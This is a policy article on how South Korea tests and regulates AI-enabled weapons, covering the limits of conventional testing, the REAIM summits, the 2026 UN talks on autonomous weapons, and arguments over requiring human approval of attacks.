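A new South Korean weapon normally goes through two rounds of tests. The first checks whether it meets its technical specifications. In the second, the service that will use it tries it in conditions close to real operations, and the military then decides whether it is fit for combat. South Korea has also ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires countries to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. These steps apply to AI weapons too, but they were designed for equipment that behaves much the same way every time.

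Software that learns from examples can pass a test for the wrong reason. Hankyoreh 21 gives the example of a system that learns to identify riflemen by the long, thin object they hold, and so might attack a civilian carrying an umbrella or a crutch. Another system might learn to attack military trucks covered in snow, and strike a civilian truck under a white sheet. Testers would miss both faults if they ran the test in summer with no umbrellas on the range.

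To be 95 percent confident that a system wrongly attacks fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles it encounters, testers need about 3,000 such encounters without an error. If the military updates the software every six months, as intended in the national AI action plan, and repeats the whole test each time, it would need about 16 encounters a day. Most would have to take place in a simulator, which can only contain situations its designers thought of.

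Two of the bills that the committee passed in April may help a little. According to the Ministry of National Defense's *Will Spare No Effort to Ensure Smooth Implementation of Legislation* (2026), one requires quality standards for each phase of a project that account for technical complexity, and the other would partly compensate companies for testing costs. Both concern how well equipment works, and neither appears to set a standard for recognising civilians.

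The published figures for the 2027 budget contain no separate line for testing, evaluation or safety work on military AI.

### From the Seoul summit to the Geneva talks

South Korea has done more to promote voluntary principles abroad than to write binding rules at home. In September 2024 it hosted the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, after the first was held in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the summit's Blueprint for Action. China attended but did not endorse it.

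The Blueprint, which is not legally binding, states that people remain responsible for the use of military AI and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines. It also calls for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. For other weapons, it calls for "appropriate human involvement", which could mean that a person approves each target or only switches the system on.

That December the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI proposed by South Korea and the Netherlands. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it. The next summit, in Spain in February 2026, had a weaker result, with 35 of the 85 countries present endorsing its document. South Korea endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

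The UN discusses autonomous weapons separately, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. South Korea voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Such votes commit a country to very little, which helps explain the wide support reported in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

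A proposal Seoul made in 2023 with the United States, Japan, Britain and others is a better guide to its position. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that countries cannot use in line with the existing laws of war. For other autonomous weapons, it suggested limiting what they target and where and how long they operate, and fitting them with devices that make them destroy or disarm themselves. Those measures would deal with much of the problem of weapons losing contact with their operators, but the proposal did not require a person to approve each attack.

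The talks then moved away from detailed safeguards. A group of government experts held its last meeting from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and its final report omitted many protections from the June draft. Hankyoreh 21 describes the main disputes:

| Safeguard in the June draft | Objections | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Countries must be able to predict, trace and explain what a weapon does | Russia, India and Israel called some of the terms unclear; Türkiye said absolute predictability was unrealistic | The University of Nottingham's delegate supplied definitions; Pakistan said it wanted predictable weapons, not perfect prediction |
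| No use when a country cannot foresee and limit the effects of an attack | Israel said the law asks only for reasonable efforts with the information available; the United States said another clause already covered this | Austria said the clause reflected existing law and had long been in the text without objections |

The report also left out a limit on how many attacks a weapon may make on its own, and a ban on letting it substantially change its targets or mission without a person's approval. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group Peace Momo, who watched the talks, said the cuts would make it harder to find out what had gone wrong after an accident. Countries also disagreed over whether to require "human judgement and control", as the June draft did, or "control and human judgement", which the United States and others preferred. Portugal and Pakistan objected to the second version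 because it could allow a machine to have control.

In November the treaty's members met to decide what to do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them for a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). The members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Any member can block a decision because the treaty works by consensus, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome. Accounts of the 2026 talks don't include South Korea's position.

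### Would binding limits make South Korea less safe?

Supporters of a treaty want rules before the weapons become too common to control. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating a treaty, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". Binding rules would also give commanders and manufacturers the same minimum standard, whereas an army can drop a voluntary principle when it becomes inconvenient.

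The main South Korean argument against close human control is speed. 정 quotes Kwak Ki-ho of the state weapons laboratory, who calls military AI a matter of survival. President Lee has also praised robots that can decide and fire on their own. The argument about speed is serious because North Korea's weapons are so close. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 50 kilometres in about 30 seconds, which leaves an officer too little time to study each target.

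But the need for speed mainly justifies automatic defences against missiles and drones, which have nobody on board. For decades, warships have carried guns that can fire at such targets automatically. A drone that spends an hour searching for trucks doesn't need to fire as quickly, and waiting a few seconds for a person to check the image would rarely decide a war. A rule could allow automatic fire at incoming weapons but require a person's approval for attacks on people or crewed vehicles.

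Jamming is a stronger argument against requiring an officer to approve every attack. Cho Myung-dae, a defence industry researcher, points out in ZDNet Korea that drones and electronic warfare in Ukraine keep changing how well armies can watch and communicate. If every attack needs a working link, the North can protect its artillery by jamming drones instead of shooting them down. An officer can approve a fixed target, such as a known gun position, before launch. This works much less well against mobile launchers, so a strict rule would be a real military disadvantage against them.

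Opponents can also point out that North Korea is outside the convention and would probably ignore any new rules. That weakens a treaty as arms control, but not as protection for civilians, which countries owe regardless of what the enemy does. South Korea has another reason to care about mistakes in the North, because its constitution claims the whole peninsula and its courts generally treat North Koreans as its nationals.

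Even so, Seoul's past choices suggest that it would hesitate to sign. It has stayed out of the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, citing the threat from North Korea. A national rule seems more realistic. South Korea could use the defence AI bill to adopt the limits on area, duration and self-disarming that it proposed in 2023, without waiting for Russia or the United States to agree.
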